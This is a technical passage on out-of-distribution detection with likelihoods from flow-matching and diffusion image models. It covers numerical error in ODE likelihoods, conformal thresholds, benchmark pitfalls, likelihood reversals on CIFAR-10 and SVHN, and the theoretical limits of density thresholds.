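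Grathwohl and colleagues state that the trace estimator added a variance below 10⁻⁴ to the log-likelihood over the validation set. This figure also seems to describe the average, so the same caution applies. A detector scores images one at a time, so the relevant check is to solve the ODE with ten different probes for each of perhaps a hundred images and compute the standard deviation of each image's log-likelihood.

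### Solver error

Solver error is harder to notice, because errors in the two terms of the log-likelihood can cancel. In the one-dimensional example, with data from N(0, 0.25), suppose we solve the ODE with four explicit Euler steps of length 0.25 from t = 1 back to t = 0. Each step uses the divergence at its starting time, and the four values are 1, −0.308, −1.2 and −1.189. Multiplying their sum by 0.25 gives a divergence integral of −0.424, while the true value is −0.693. The position moves from 0.5 through 0.375, 0.404 and 0.525 to 0.681, while the true noise vector is 1.

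The base log-density at 0.681 is −1.151, so the computed log-likelihood is −1.151 + 0.424 = −0.727. The correct value is −0.726. The base term is too high by 0.27 and the volume correction is too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel at this input, but they don't at others.

| Input x | Noise vector, 4 steps | True noise vector | Log-likelihood, 4 steps | Log-likelihood, 8 steps | True log-likelihood |
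|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.495 | −0.356 | −0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.681 | 1 | −0.727 | −0.700 | −0.726 |
| 1 | 1.362 | 2 | −1.422 | −1.732 | −2.226 |
| 2 | 2.724 | 4 | −4.206 | −5.861 | −8.226 |

Doubling the number of steps moves the result at x = 0.5 away from the true value, which shows that the earlier agreement was accidental. The error also varies with the input. With four steps, the log-likelihood is too low for the most ordinary input and far too high for the most extreme one, which shrinks the difference between them from 8 nats to 3.7. The exponentials of the four-step values integrate to 1.12 over all x instead of 1, so they don't form a probability density. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates the velocity four times per step, removes most of the error with the same four steps. It gives −2.224 at x = 1.

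Another check is the round trip from data to noise and back. Four Euler steps forward from the noise vector 0.681 lead to 0.232, far from the original 0.5. The divergence integral is −0.424 on the way out and −0.924 on the way back, though the two should agree. It is worth comparing both the position and the integral, using the same probe in each direction, because the position alone can understate the error. This flow halves distances on the way to the data, so an error of 0.1 in the noise vector becomes an error of only 0.05 in x.

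On images, coarse steps give absurd likelihoods. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of Euler steps. The result was 3.12 bpd with 1,024 steps, −9.93 with 8 steps and −111.19 with a single step.

A likely reason is that images hardly vary in many directions, and in those directions the divergence changes abruptly near the data. In a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula for the straight path gives a divergence of 1 at t = 1 and about −50 at t = 0.99. A solver with steps of length 1/8 skips over this change. An adaptive solver shortens its steps there, and according to Ai and colleagues, an accurate likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the network.

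An adaptive solver's tolerance limits the estimated error of each step but doesn't directly limit the error of the final log-likelihood. SciPy's Runge–Kutta solver, which Song and colleagues use, also averages the squared error over all components of the equation, and for a CIFAR-10 image the running total for the log-likelihood is only one of 3,073 components. If a program solves a batch of images as one system, the images share the same steps, so the result for one image can depend slightly on which others are in the batch.

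The practical check is to lower both tolerances tenfold, say from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and measure how much each image's log-likelihood changes. Changing the tolerances has no effect with a fixed-step solver, such as the one Rasineni and Bhavishya use with steps of 0.05, so one has to halve the step instead.

### Pixel noise and the cut-off near the data

Dequantization, the noise that turns whole-number pixel values into continuous ones, also affects the result. Let y be an image with whole-number pixels, u uniform noise between 0 and 1 in each pixel, and P(y) the probability that the model gives to the whole cube of continuous images y + u. The logarithm is concave, so

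$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log p(y+u)] \le \log\int p(y+u)\,du = \log P(y) \le 0.$$

The average log-density is therefore a lower bound on the log-probability of the original image. This means that when the noise is uniform, a correct calculation on the pixel scale cannot average below 0 bpd, so a result like −9.93 bpd indicates an error.

Uniform noise doesn't suit every model. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes a mismatch in diffusion models, which are trained with Gaussian noise around the whole-number values but tested with uniform noise. In *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023), noise from a truncated normal distribution gave slightly better likelihoods than noise from a learned distribution, and uniform noise gave bad ones. A detector should at least use the same kind of noise for every input, because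 a change in the noise could look like a difference between datasets.

We can tighten the lower bound by averaging the density over K noise draws before taking the logarithm, as *Diffusion Models With Learned Adaptive Noise* does with K = 20. The trace must be accurate because the average gives the most weight to draws whose densities are overestimated. Random trace error therefore raises the result, and part of the apparent improvement may be spurious.

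The right cut-off time for a diffusion model depends on the pixel noise. If the solver starts at t = 1 − δ, it computes the density of slightly noisy images, so the input should contain about that much noise. *Improved Techniques* found that a start time suited to truncated-normal noise gave bad likelihoods with uniform noise, which is stronger. One should therefore repeat the calculation with several cut-offs for the kind of noise in use. A smaller δ brings the input closer to the data distribution, but the network may be unreliable at noise levels that were rare in its training.

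### Errors that a better solver cannot remove

Solving the equation exactly still gives only the density of the trained model, which flow matching doesn't directly maximize. A velocity field with small errors can still have a large error in its divergence. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(1000x) in the velocity never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative reaches 10.

Huang, Transue and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence*, work out how such errors reach the density. Let u be the correct velocity field, v the learned one, and p_t the correct density. If we follow the learned flow, the gap between the correct and learned densities changes because of a source term proportional to

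$$\operatorname{div}(u-v) + (u-v)\cdot\nabla\log p_t.$$

The flow-matching loss controls the size of u − v but not its divergence. Huang and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities, is at most half the average absolute value of this expression. They compute a version of the expression from individual training pairs and train on a weighted sum of this new term and the usual loss. Training on the new term alone worked poorly, because its two parts can cancel while the velocity is still wrong. They report better likelihoods and samples on several tasks.

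The mathematics for diffusion models is similar. According to the survey *Diffusion Models* (2022), the ODE likelihood can be bounded if training controls the errors in the score and in its first and second derivatives (first-, second- and third-order score matching). New probes and tighter tolerances can't reveal these errors, because they only bring the computed likelihood closer to the density of the same imperfect model. Comparing the bpd of several models on held-out images gives some idea of the errors, but only for in-distribution data.

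Many diffusion papers report a variational bound instead of an ODE likelihood. The bound applies to the model that the random sampler defines, and *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* points out that this model's density at a given image can't be evaluated exactly. Since the ODE defines a separate model, its log-likelihood can lie above or below the bound, and the difference doesn't measure how loose the bound is. The bound needs no Jacobian products, but for discrete-step models it still sums terms over hundreds or thousands of network evaluations. If the bound and the ODE likelihood rank inputs differently, more accurate integration won't show which ranking is better, but a detector has to use the same one throughout.

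### Faster evaluation

Several recent methods train an extra network output to predict the divergence. Ai and colleagues predict the average divergence and average velocity over a long stretch of the path, so that a solver can take a few large steps. Their best version matched the original CIFAR-10 model's 3.12 bpd in 8 steps, but gave 2.87 in 4 steps and 1.62 in one. A version built on another fast sampler gave 2.38 in 8 steps, so a plausible-looking value can still be far off. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) proposes a loss for the same purpose that avoids computing the divergence during training.

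Jagwani and colleagues keep the full path but replace the trace with a learned prediction. On CIFAR-10, this cut evaluations from 980 to 250 and made the calculation about seven times faster. The mean rose from 3.403 to 3.428 bpd, a difference of 53 nats per image.

The spread of the bpd across the test images is more worrying for detection. The standard deviation was 0.583 with one probe, 0.580 with two, and 0.44 with the learned prediction. Going from one probe to two halves the variance of the random error but barely changed the spread, so removing that error entirely should leave a standard deviation of about 0.577. The learned prediction's is much lower, so it has probably also flattened real differences between images.

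Both groups train their predictors on data from the original model's training distribution, but a detector will also use them on out-of-distribution images, where they may not be accurate. Anyone using such a shortcut should first compare it with the full calculation on both kinds of input.

A more drastic shortcut is to leave out the divergence. *MATCH* (Kruse, Schween and Rosenhahn, 2026), which detects factory defects, computes its score from only the base density of the noise vector. Dropping the divergence term made the detector fast enough for a production line without harming detection performance. However, the method works on features from a pretrained network, and its score is no longer a likelihood without that term.

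### Whether the ranking survives

Numerical error matters for a detector only if it changes the order of the inputs or moves them across the threshold. To test this directly, one can recompute the likelihoods of a few hundred ID and a few hundred OOD images, first with new probes and pixel noise, then with tighter tolerances. One then compares the AUROC and the order of the images within each set between runs, since the AUROC can stay the same while individual images change places.

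Random errors of hundreds of nats may have little effect on detection. For example, if the log-likelihoods in both sets follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 0.58 bpd, about the spread among CIFAR-10 images above, and the AUROC is 0.80, then adding an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bpd (more than 200 nats) to every image lowers the AUROC only to about 0.797. The difference between the two datasets' averages is also usually large compared with 0.1 bpd. Smaller errors can matter when a detector subtracts one model's log-likelihood from another's on the same image. An error of 0.01 bpd, which multiplies or divides the density by nearly two billion, can then decide the result.

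If the scores are roughly Gaussian, zero-mean random error pulls the AUROC towards 0.5 but cannot push it below 0.5. To produce a likelihood reversal, numerical error would have to systematically raise the likelihoods of OOD images relative to those of in-distribution images. A coarse solver could introduce this bias, as the Euler example suggests, and so could a poor cut-off or a learned divergence.

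But Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in Glow and PixelCNN, which use neither an ODE solver nor a trace estimate. In *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, Rao and Moyer (2026) report that the likelihoods of rectified flow, the straight-path form of flow matching, depend on an image's visual complexity in the same way as those of the older models. If a reversal persists with new probes, tighter tolerances and different cut-offs, the density the model has learned is almost certainly the cause.

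## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

The detector flags an input as OOD if its log-likelihood falls below a chosen threshold. Held-out ID images are enough to control the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of ID inputs the detector flags. The fraction of OOD inputs it catches depends on where those inputs come from, so measuring it requires testing on OOD data.

### The rank-based p-value

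Set aside n ID images that played no part in training, and compute the detection score s(x) = −log p(x) for each. These images are the calibration set. For a new input x, count the calibration images whose scores are at least as high as its own, and compute

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags x if u(x) ≤ α, where α is the acceptable false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse u(x), known as a conformal p-value, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. For example, if 29 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as x, then u(x) = 30/1,000 = 0.03, and a detector with α = 0.05 flags x. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.05, the rule flags any input that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score, so the detector can compare each input with that single threshold instead of repeating the count.

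The guarantee follows from symmetry. If x is an ID input, then x and the calibration images are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. When we sort them by score, x is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, so it lands among the top 50 of 1,000 with probability 5%. Ties can only increase u(x), which makes false alarms rarer. The guarantee holds even if the density is inaccurate. It also holds despite random error in the trace estimate, provided the program treats calibration images and new inputs alike, with the same solver tolerances, pixel noise and number of probes.

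The 1 in the numerator counts x itself and keeps u(x) from falling below 1/(n + 1). A detector with 99 calibration images and a limit of 0.5% would therefore never flag anything.

The calibration images must be separate from the training images, because a model usually gives its training images a somewhat higher likelihood. The Glow model in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* averaged 3.386 bpd on its CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 on test images, a difference of 166 nats per image. A threshold set on the training images would therefore flag too many new ID inputs. Images used to select the final version of the network can introduce a milder form of the same bias. The calibration images must also come from the same distribution as the ID inputs the detector will receive in use. If the camera changes, for example, the guarantee no longer holds until the threshold is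 recalibrated on images from the new camera.

Even under these conditions, the guaranteed 5% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and a practitioner has only one. The true false alarm rate varies between sets, following a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The standard deviation measures how far the rate is likely to be from its average.

| Calibration images | Standard deviation for α = 5% | Standard deviation for α = 1% |
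|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| 999 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4,999 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The spread relative to α is roughly 1/√(αn), so setting a low false alarm rate accurately takes many more calibration images. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that give a guarantee for the user's own calibration set. The user chooses a small δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate stays within its limit at all thresholds simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the stricter detector flags fewer inputs, including fewer out-of-distribution ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) applies a similar correction to test results, replacing the measured false positive rate with a conservative estimate before computing AUROC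 and FPR95.

None of this limits the number of missed OOD inputs. Suppose a model gives every OOD input a higher likelihood than any ID image. Each OOD input then has a p-value of 1, and the detector catches none of them, while its false alarm rate is still 5%. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out that controlling the miss rate requires assuming some relation between the OOD and ID distributions.

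### How many alarms are right

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and that the detector catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It correctly flags 80 inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so only 14% of its alarms are right. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 99 inputs, and 45% of its alarms would be right if it still caught 80 OOD inputs. In practice, it would catch fewer, because a lower false alarm rate requires a stricter threshold.

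For the same reason, the precision that a paper reports (the share of alarms that are correct) depends on the mix of inputs in its test. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses the likelihood of a flow-matching model to block synthetic queries from attackers trying to copy a classifier. Its test used 200 genuine CIFAR-10 images and 200 synthetic queries from each of two attacks. Against one attack, the detector caught 96.5% of the synthetic queries and falsely flagged 17% of the genuine images, which gives a precision of 0.85. If only 1 query in 100 were synthetic, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.05.

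A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a well-chosen threshold. In Schwarzer and colleagues' other attack, the AUROC was 1.000, so some threshold would have separated the two sets almost perfectly. But they had picked theirs by examining the log-likelihoods of validation images, and it gave a false alarm rate of 17%. A rank-based threshold at 5% would have flagged about 10 of the 200 genuine images instead of 34, and with such a high AUROC it would also have caught nearly all the synthetic queries.

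When inputs arrive in batches, one can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. At most about m × αk/m = αk ID inputs should have p-values that small, which is a share α of the k alarms. The p-values all use the same calibration set, so they depend on one another, a complication that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as the main challenge.

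Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works on average over calibration sets. Other ways of combining p-values can fail, such as Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms to test whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration images, its error rate rises from the nominal 5% to about 20% in large samples.

Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't make a weak detector stronger. To catch 80 of the 100 OOD inputs in the example while limiting that rate to 10%, the procedure needs a p-value cutoff of about 0.0009. P-values that small require more than 1,100 calibration images, and with a set of about that size, each of the 80 inputs has to score higher than every calibration image.

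### What to test on

Testing a detector on a single pair of datasets can be very misleading. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reports a more thorough test, in which diffusion models were trained on five image datasets and each was tested against the other four. One of the detectors flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.90 against SVHN but only 0.34 against CelebA, so testing on SVHN alone would have hidden the failure on CelebA. Each pair also needs testing in both directions, since a detector that works when trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 may fail when the two are swapped.

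Histograms of the log-likelihoods should accompany the AUROC. Suppose the ID and OOD log-likelihoods are both Gaussian with the same mean, and the ID standard deviation is 1. The AUROC is then 0.5 for any OOD standard deviation. But a threshold with 5% false alarms catches 21% of the OOD inputs if the OOD standard deviation is 2, and only 0.05% if it is 0.5. A histogram shows this difference in spread, and also whether a whole dataset has shifted or a few outliers have moved the average.

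Foreign datasets differ from the training data in many ways at once, whereas artificial corruptions change one thing at a time. CIFAR-10-C, a standard benchmark, applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity, which makes 95 test sets. A useful detector should get better at telling corrupted images from clean ones as the severity increases.

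The average AUROC of Glow's likelihood does not rise with the severity of the corruption. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 0.607 at the lowest severity and 0.577 at the highest. On a similar benchmark of ImageNet photographs, it fell from 0.352 to 0.347. Glow was very sensitive to noise but gave blurred and colour-shifted images a high likelihood, so the averages combine opposite results. It is therefore better to report the AUROC for each type of corruption separately, and ideally for each severity too.

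A full set of likelihood tests takes a lot of computation. Bomatter and colleagues needed about six minutes per 1,000 images on one GPU, which came to roughly 100 hours for all the corrupted images. A sample of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images is enough for a first look, since the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is then about 0.013. Resampling the test images gives a confidence interval, but the interval doesn't account for differences between training runs. Measuring those requires training several models.

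### The resolution trap

Image collections often differ in resolution, and resizing them carelessly to match can let a detector separate them almost perfectly without learning anything about their content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) demonstrated this with DiffPath, a detector that measures how an image changes along its path to noise. The network took images of 64 × 64 pixels, so the smaller CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged, which blurred them because the new pixels were interpolated from their neighbours. The larger CelebA photographs were shrunk, which did not blur them.

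With this resizing, DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999. Heng and colleagues then shrank the CelebA photographs to 32 × 32 before enlarging both sets to 64 × 64, so that both had the same blur. The AUROC fell to 0.502, which is chance level. With CelebA as the ID data instead, it fell from 0.998 to 0.807. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN stayed at 0.856, as expected, because both datasets have the same original resolution.

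The remedy is to first reduce every dataset to the lowest original resolution. Images then don't need to be enlarged for a model that works at 32 × 32. Other differences in processing, such as image compression strength, could leave similar traces, so it helps to check how each dataset was prepared.

### The first reports of the reversal

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained one small Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They measured each model's average bits per dimension on its training images, on test images from the same dataset, and on images of the same format from a different dataset. They also tested images of a single colour and images of random pixels.

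| Images | Glow trained on FashionMNIST (bpd) | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 (bpd) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| Test images from the same collection | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Foreign collection | 1.833 (MNIST) | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Constant image | 0.339 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

Each model gave the out-of-distribution dataset a higher likelihood than its own training images, by about one bit per dimension (bpd). Histograms showed that the whole dataset had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. A Glow model trained only on the house numbers in SVHN reached 2.057 bpd on SVHN test images, and the model trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 was only 0.33 bpd worse on them.

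The same reversal occurred with other data and other models. Glow trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to faces. When trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, it assigned much higher likelihood to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the reversal on both of the original pairs. However, the reversal did not occur when Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

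Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the change-of-variables formula to find out why SVHN got a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. The base density of the noise vector was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. To remove this effect, they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. SVHN still got the higher likelihood, now through the base density alone. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets, which fits the paper's proposed explanation based on pixel variance.

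### Flow matching and diffusion models

Newer models generate far better images than the Glow of 2018, so their densities might also rank images more sensibly. Bomatter and colleagues tested this directly for flow matching. They trained one model each on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, using a U-Net, the usual network for diffusion models, and the straight path between noise and data. They shrank the CelebA images to 32 × 32, the size of the others, so that differences in resolution wouldn't distort the comparison. They trained each model for 500,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. They then used an adaptive solver to compute the log-likelihoods of test images from all three collections.

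Heng and colleagues ran the same comparisons with diffusion models two years earlier. They used the variational bound instead of the ODE likelihood but got very similar results.

| Training data (ID) | Foreign data (OOD) | AUROC, flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues) | AUROC, diffusion (Heng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.091 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.574 |
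| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.814 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.105 |

Detection is almost perfect when the model is trained on house numbers, but when house numbers are the foreign data, the model usually gives them higher likelihoods than images from its own distribution. The AUROC is then 0.105, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. If the log-likelihoods of both datasets were Gaussian with equal spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 3 in 10,000 house numbers, compared with 5% for flagging images at random. House numbers made up 72% of the images in that test, yet the 150 images with the lowest likelihood were all from CIFAR-10, so the detector's strongest alarms were all false.

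Ding and colleagues found the reversal in diffusion models with likelihoods from the probability flow ODE, so the variational bound is not responsible for it. However, they show only a histogram and give no AUROC. Heng and colleagues also report results for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs much like CIFAR-10 but with different classes of object. The AUROC was 0.521, so the likelihood hardly distinguished the two collections.

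### Smoothing raises likelihood and noise lowers it

The corrupted CIFAR-10 images give a clearer idea of what affects the likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on all 19 corruptions, pooling the five severities of each.

| Kind of change | AUROC of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 1.00, shot 1.00, impulse 1.00, speckle 1.00 |
| Blur | Gaussian 0.20, zoom 0.20, defocus 0.26, motion 0.26, glass 0.84 |
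| Lower contrast or haze | Contrast 0.19, fog 0.33 |
| Frost, spatter and snow | Frost 0.81, spatter 0.77, snow 0.69 |
| Other changes | Brightness 0.68, pixelation 0.61, saturation 0.57, JPEG compression 0.45, elastic distortion 0.40 |

The average is 0.59, but hardly any of the individual results are close to it. The model detects all four kinds of noise almost perfectly, but it gives images with reduced contrast, and most blurred images, a higher likelihood than the clean originals. A detector based on this model would therefore catch sensor noise but miss blur from an out-of-focus lens.

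The same tendency appears in the earlier experiments. Under Glow, constant images, which have no detail, had the highest likelihood, and random pixels had the lowest. House numbers mostly show a few plain strokes on a fairly even background, so they are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles. That would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, and why a model trained on house numbers easily rejects CIFAR-10.

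Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would raise the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.895, but it would lower the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 1.00 to about 0, so it would not solve the problem. Resizing mistakes would also distort a likelihood test. Enlarging only the ID images would blur them and raise their likelihood, making the detector look better than it is, while enlarging only the OOD images would make it look worse.

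Some corruptions don't fit the pattern neatly. Glass blur has an AUROC of 0.84, probably because it swaps neighbouring pixels at random, which adds disorder as well as blur. Frost and spatter lay new texture over the image, which may explain why its likelihood falls. Brightness is harder to explain, since brightening an image adds no detail, yet the model tends to give the brighter version a lower likelihood.

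## What density cannot show even when the model is perfect

When a detector gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs of cats and trucks, its model may have learned the wrong density, or density may be the wrong quantity to threshold. To isolate the second possibility, suppose the model is perfect, so that p(x) is the true density of the ID data. A threshold on p(x) can still fail. The density does not depend on where the OOD inputs lie, and the ranking it gives inputs can change with the coordinates. The threshold also accepts high-density points in regions where samples almost never fall. Researchers disagree about whether any of these problems explains such reversals on images.

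### The best test compares two densities

Let q(x) be the density of the OOD inputs. A detector that flags a small region of volume V around x flags a share p(x)V of the ID inputs and a share q(x)V of the OOD inputs. To detect the most OOD inputs at a fixed false alarm rate, it should first flag the regions where q(x)/p(x) is highest, because they add the most detections per false alarm, and stop when it reaches that rate. This is the idea behind the Neyman–Pearson lemma: for two known distributions, no test with the same false alarm rate detects more OOD inputs than a threshold on the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x).

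The Neyman–Pearson lemma holds at every false alarm rate, so ranking inputs by the ratio q(x)/p(x) also gives the highest possible AUROC. The share α of OOD inputs in the stream doesn't change this ranking, because the probability that x is OOD, αq(x)/(αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)), rises with the ratio for any α between 0 and 1.

A detector that uses only p(x) can do much worse than one that uses the likelihood ratio. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(1, 1). The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is exp(x − ½), so the best test flags large values of x, and its AUROC is 0.760. A threshold on p(x) flags both tails, and half of its false alarms fall in the left one, where OOD inputs are rarer than ID inputs. Its AUROC is 0.635, even though the density is exactly right.

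Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that ranking by p(x) matches ranking by the ratio q(x)/p(x) only if the ratio depends on x through p(x) alone. Inputs with equal p must then also have equal q. A constant q meets this condition, since the ratio is then c/p(x), which is highest where p(x) is lowest. So if OOD inputs are uniform over the region where ID inputs can occur, thresholding the density gives the best possible AUROC. Bishop had already derived the same threshold rule for a novel class spread evenly over a region.

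Uniform OOD data are the simplest case in which a threshold on p(x) is optimal, but there are others. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio of OOD to ID density, q(x)/p(x), grows with |x|, so a threshold on p(x) is again optimal, with an AUROC of 0.705. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.5 instead, inputs with the same p(x) still have the same q(x), but the ratio is now highest at zero. The density p(x) then ranks inputs in the reverse of the optimal order, and the AUROC is 0.295.

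Järve and colleagues suggest uniformity as a possible assumption when we have no idea where OOD inputs will fall. This assumption is stronger than it seems, because "uniform" depends on the region. No uniform distribution exists over an unbounded space, since its total mass would be infinite. One does exist over the cube of all possible pixel values, but a draw from it is an image of random pixels, and models already give such images very low likelihoods. House numbers, faces and blurred photographs together fill a vanishingly small part of the cube, so the optimality result doesn't apply to them.

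Low density also marks an input as unusual, which doesn't mean that it came from a different distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates OOD detection from anomaly detection because an anomaly may be a rare member of the training distribution and needn't indicate any shift.

### The same inputs in other coordinates

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on the coordinates. If Y is uniform on [1, 10], then log Y is not, so assuming a uniform Y leads to a different detector than assuming a uniform log Y. Le Lan and Dinh's main objection to density thresholds is a general form of this problem.

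Let x follow N(0, 1), and let y = exp(x) be another representation of the same inputs. This map is invertible, so x and y contain the same information. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of y is the density of x divided by dy/dx = exp(x).

| Input | Density in x | y | Density in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.399 |
| x = −1 | 0.242 | 0.368 | 0.658 |

The densest input is at x = 0 when density is measured in x, but at x = −1 when it is measured in y. The change of coordinate also affects which inputs the detector flags. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector in x accepts inputs from x = −1.96 to x = 1.96, while the detector in y accepts inputs from x = −3.65 to x = 1.65. So only the detector in x flags an input at x = −3.

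The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because the change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor.

Le Lan and Dinh turn the example into a principle that, given unlimited data and a model of unlimited capacity, a detector's decisions should not change under any continuous invertible change of representation. They show that density thresholds violate this principle. Under mild conditions, some invertible map makes the ID data uniform on a cube, where every input has the same density and p(x) can no longer rank them. Another map can give the inputs any ranking. For a desired density s(x), positive and bounded away from zero, this map changes only the last of the 3,072 coordinates, replacing it with the integral of p/s along it. The derivative of the new coordinate is p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s.

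Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help either. Suppose points are spread evenly over a disc, and we rotate the centre by half a turn and the rings around it by smaller and smaller angles, down to zero at the edge. The points remain evenly spread, but two points on opposite sides of the centre have traded places. Using this construction, Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions an invertible map can exchange the densities of any two inputs while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, unchanged. A model that maps data to Gaussian noise can therefore send a given input to a dense or a sparse part of the noise distribution.

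Ordinary image processing includes maps of the same kind as these artificial examples. Image files store roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity at each pixel. Converting a stored value v back to intensity, v^2.2, divides its density by 2.2 v^1.2, which is larger for brighter pixels. If every pixel value in one image is half that in another, the conversion raises the darker image's log-density by 1.2 bits per dimension relative to the brighter one's. The 2018 Glow model gave house numbers a log-likelihood 1.08 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10 test images. Le Lan and Dinh also mention camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and arbitrary downsampling as transformations that few users of a dataset consider.

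Image files hold whole numbers, so each image has a probability, and relabelling the pixel values can't change that probability once the 256 levels are fixed. But the probabilities depend on how the levels are chosen. Levels evenly spaced in light intensity, for example, would merge many dark shades that the usual format keeps apart. Le Lan and Dinh regard this choice as a form of prior knowledge, with the advantage that the designer has to make it openly.

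Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always find coordinates in which the OOD data are uniform. In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function of the OOD density q gives such a coordinate. Its derivative is q(x), so the ID density p(x) becomes p(x)/q(x) in the new coordinate. Thresholding the density there is the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio in the original coordinate, and finding the new coordinate requires knowing q, just as computing the ratio does. In practice, detectors that use a ratio replace the unknown q with a second model or an image compressor.

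### High density without mass

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has a log-density at x equal to a constant minus ½‖x‖². For a sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal variables. Each square has mean 1, so ‖x‖² averages 3,072. The log-density at the origin is therefore 1,536 nats higher than the average over samples, or 0.72 bits per dimension.

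Yet the samples never come near it. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows like r^3071, so the probability of landing at radius r is proportional to

$$r^{3071}\,e^{-r^2/2}.$$

As the distance r from the origin increases, the density falls and the volume at that distance grows. Their product peaks sharply at r of about 55.4. The standard deviation of r is only about 0.7, so about 95% of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the origin. Fewer than one in a trillion lie within 50.

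If we centre the Gaussian on a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but every sample looks like noise. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that something similar was happening in image models. Their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one. Models trained on CIFAR-10 likewise gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but did not generate images that looked like house numbers.

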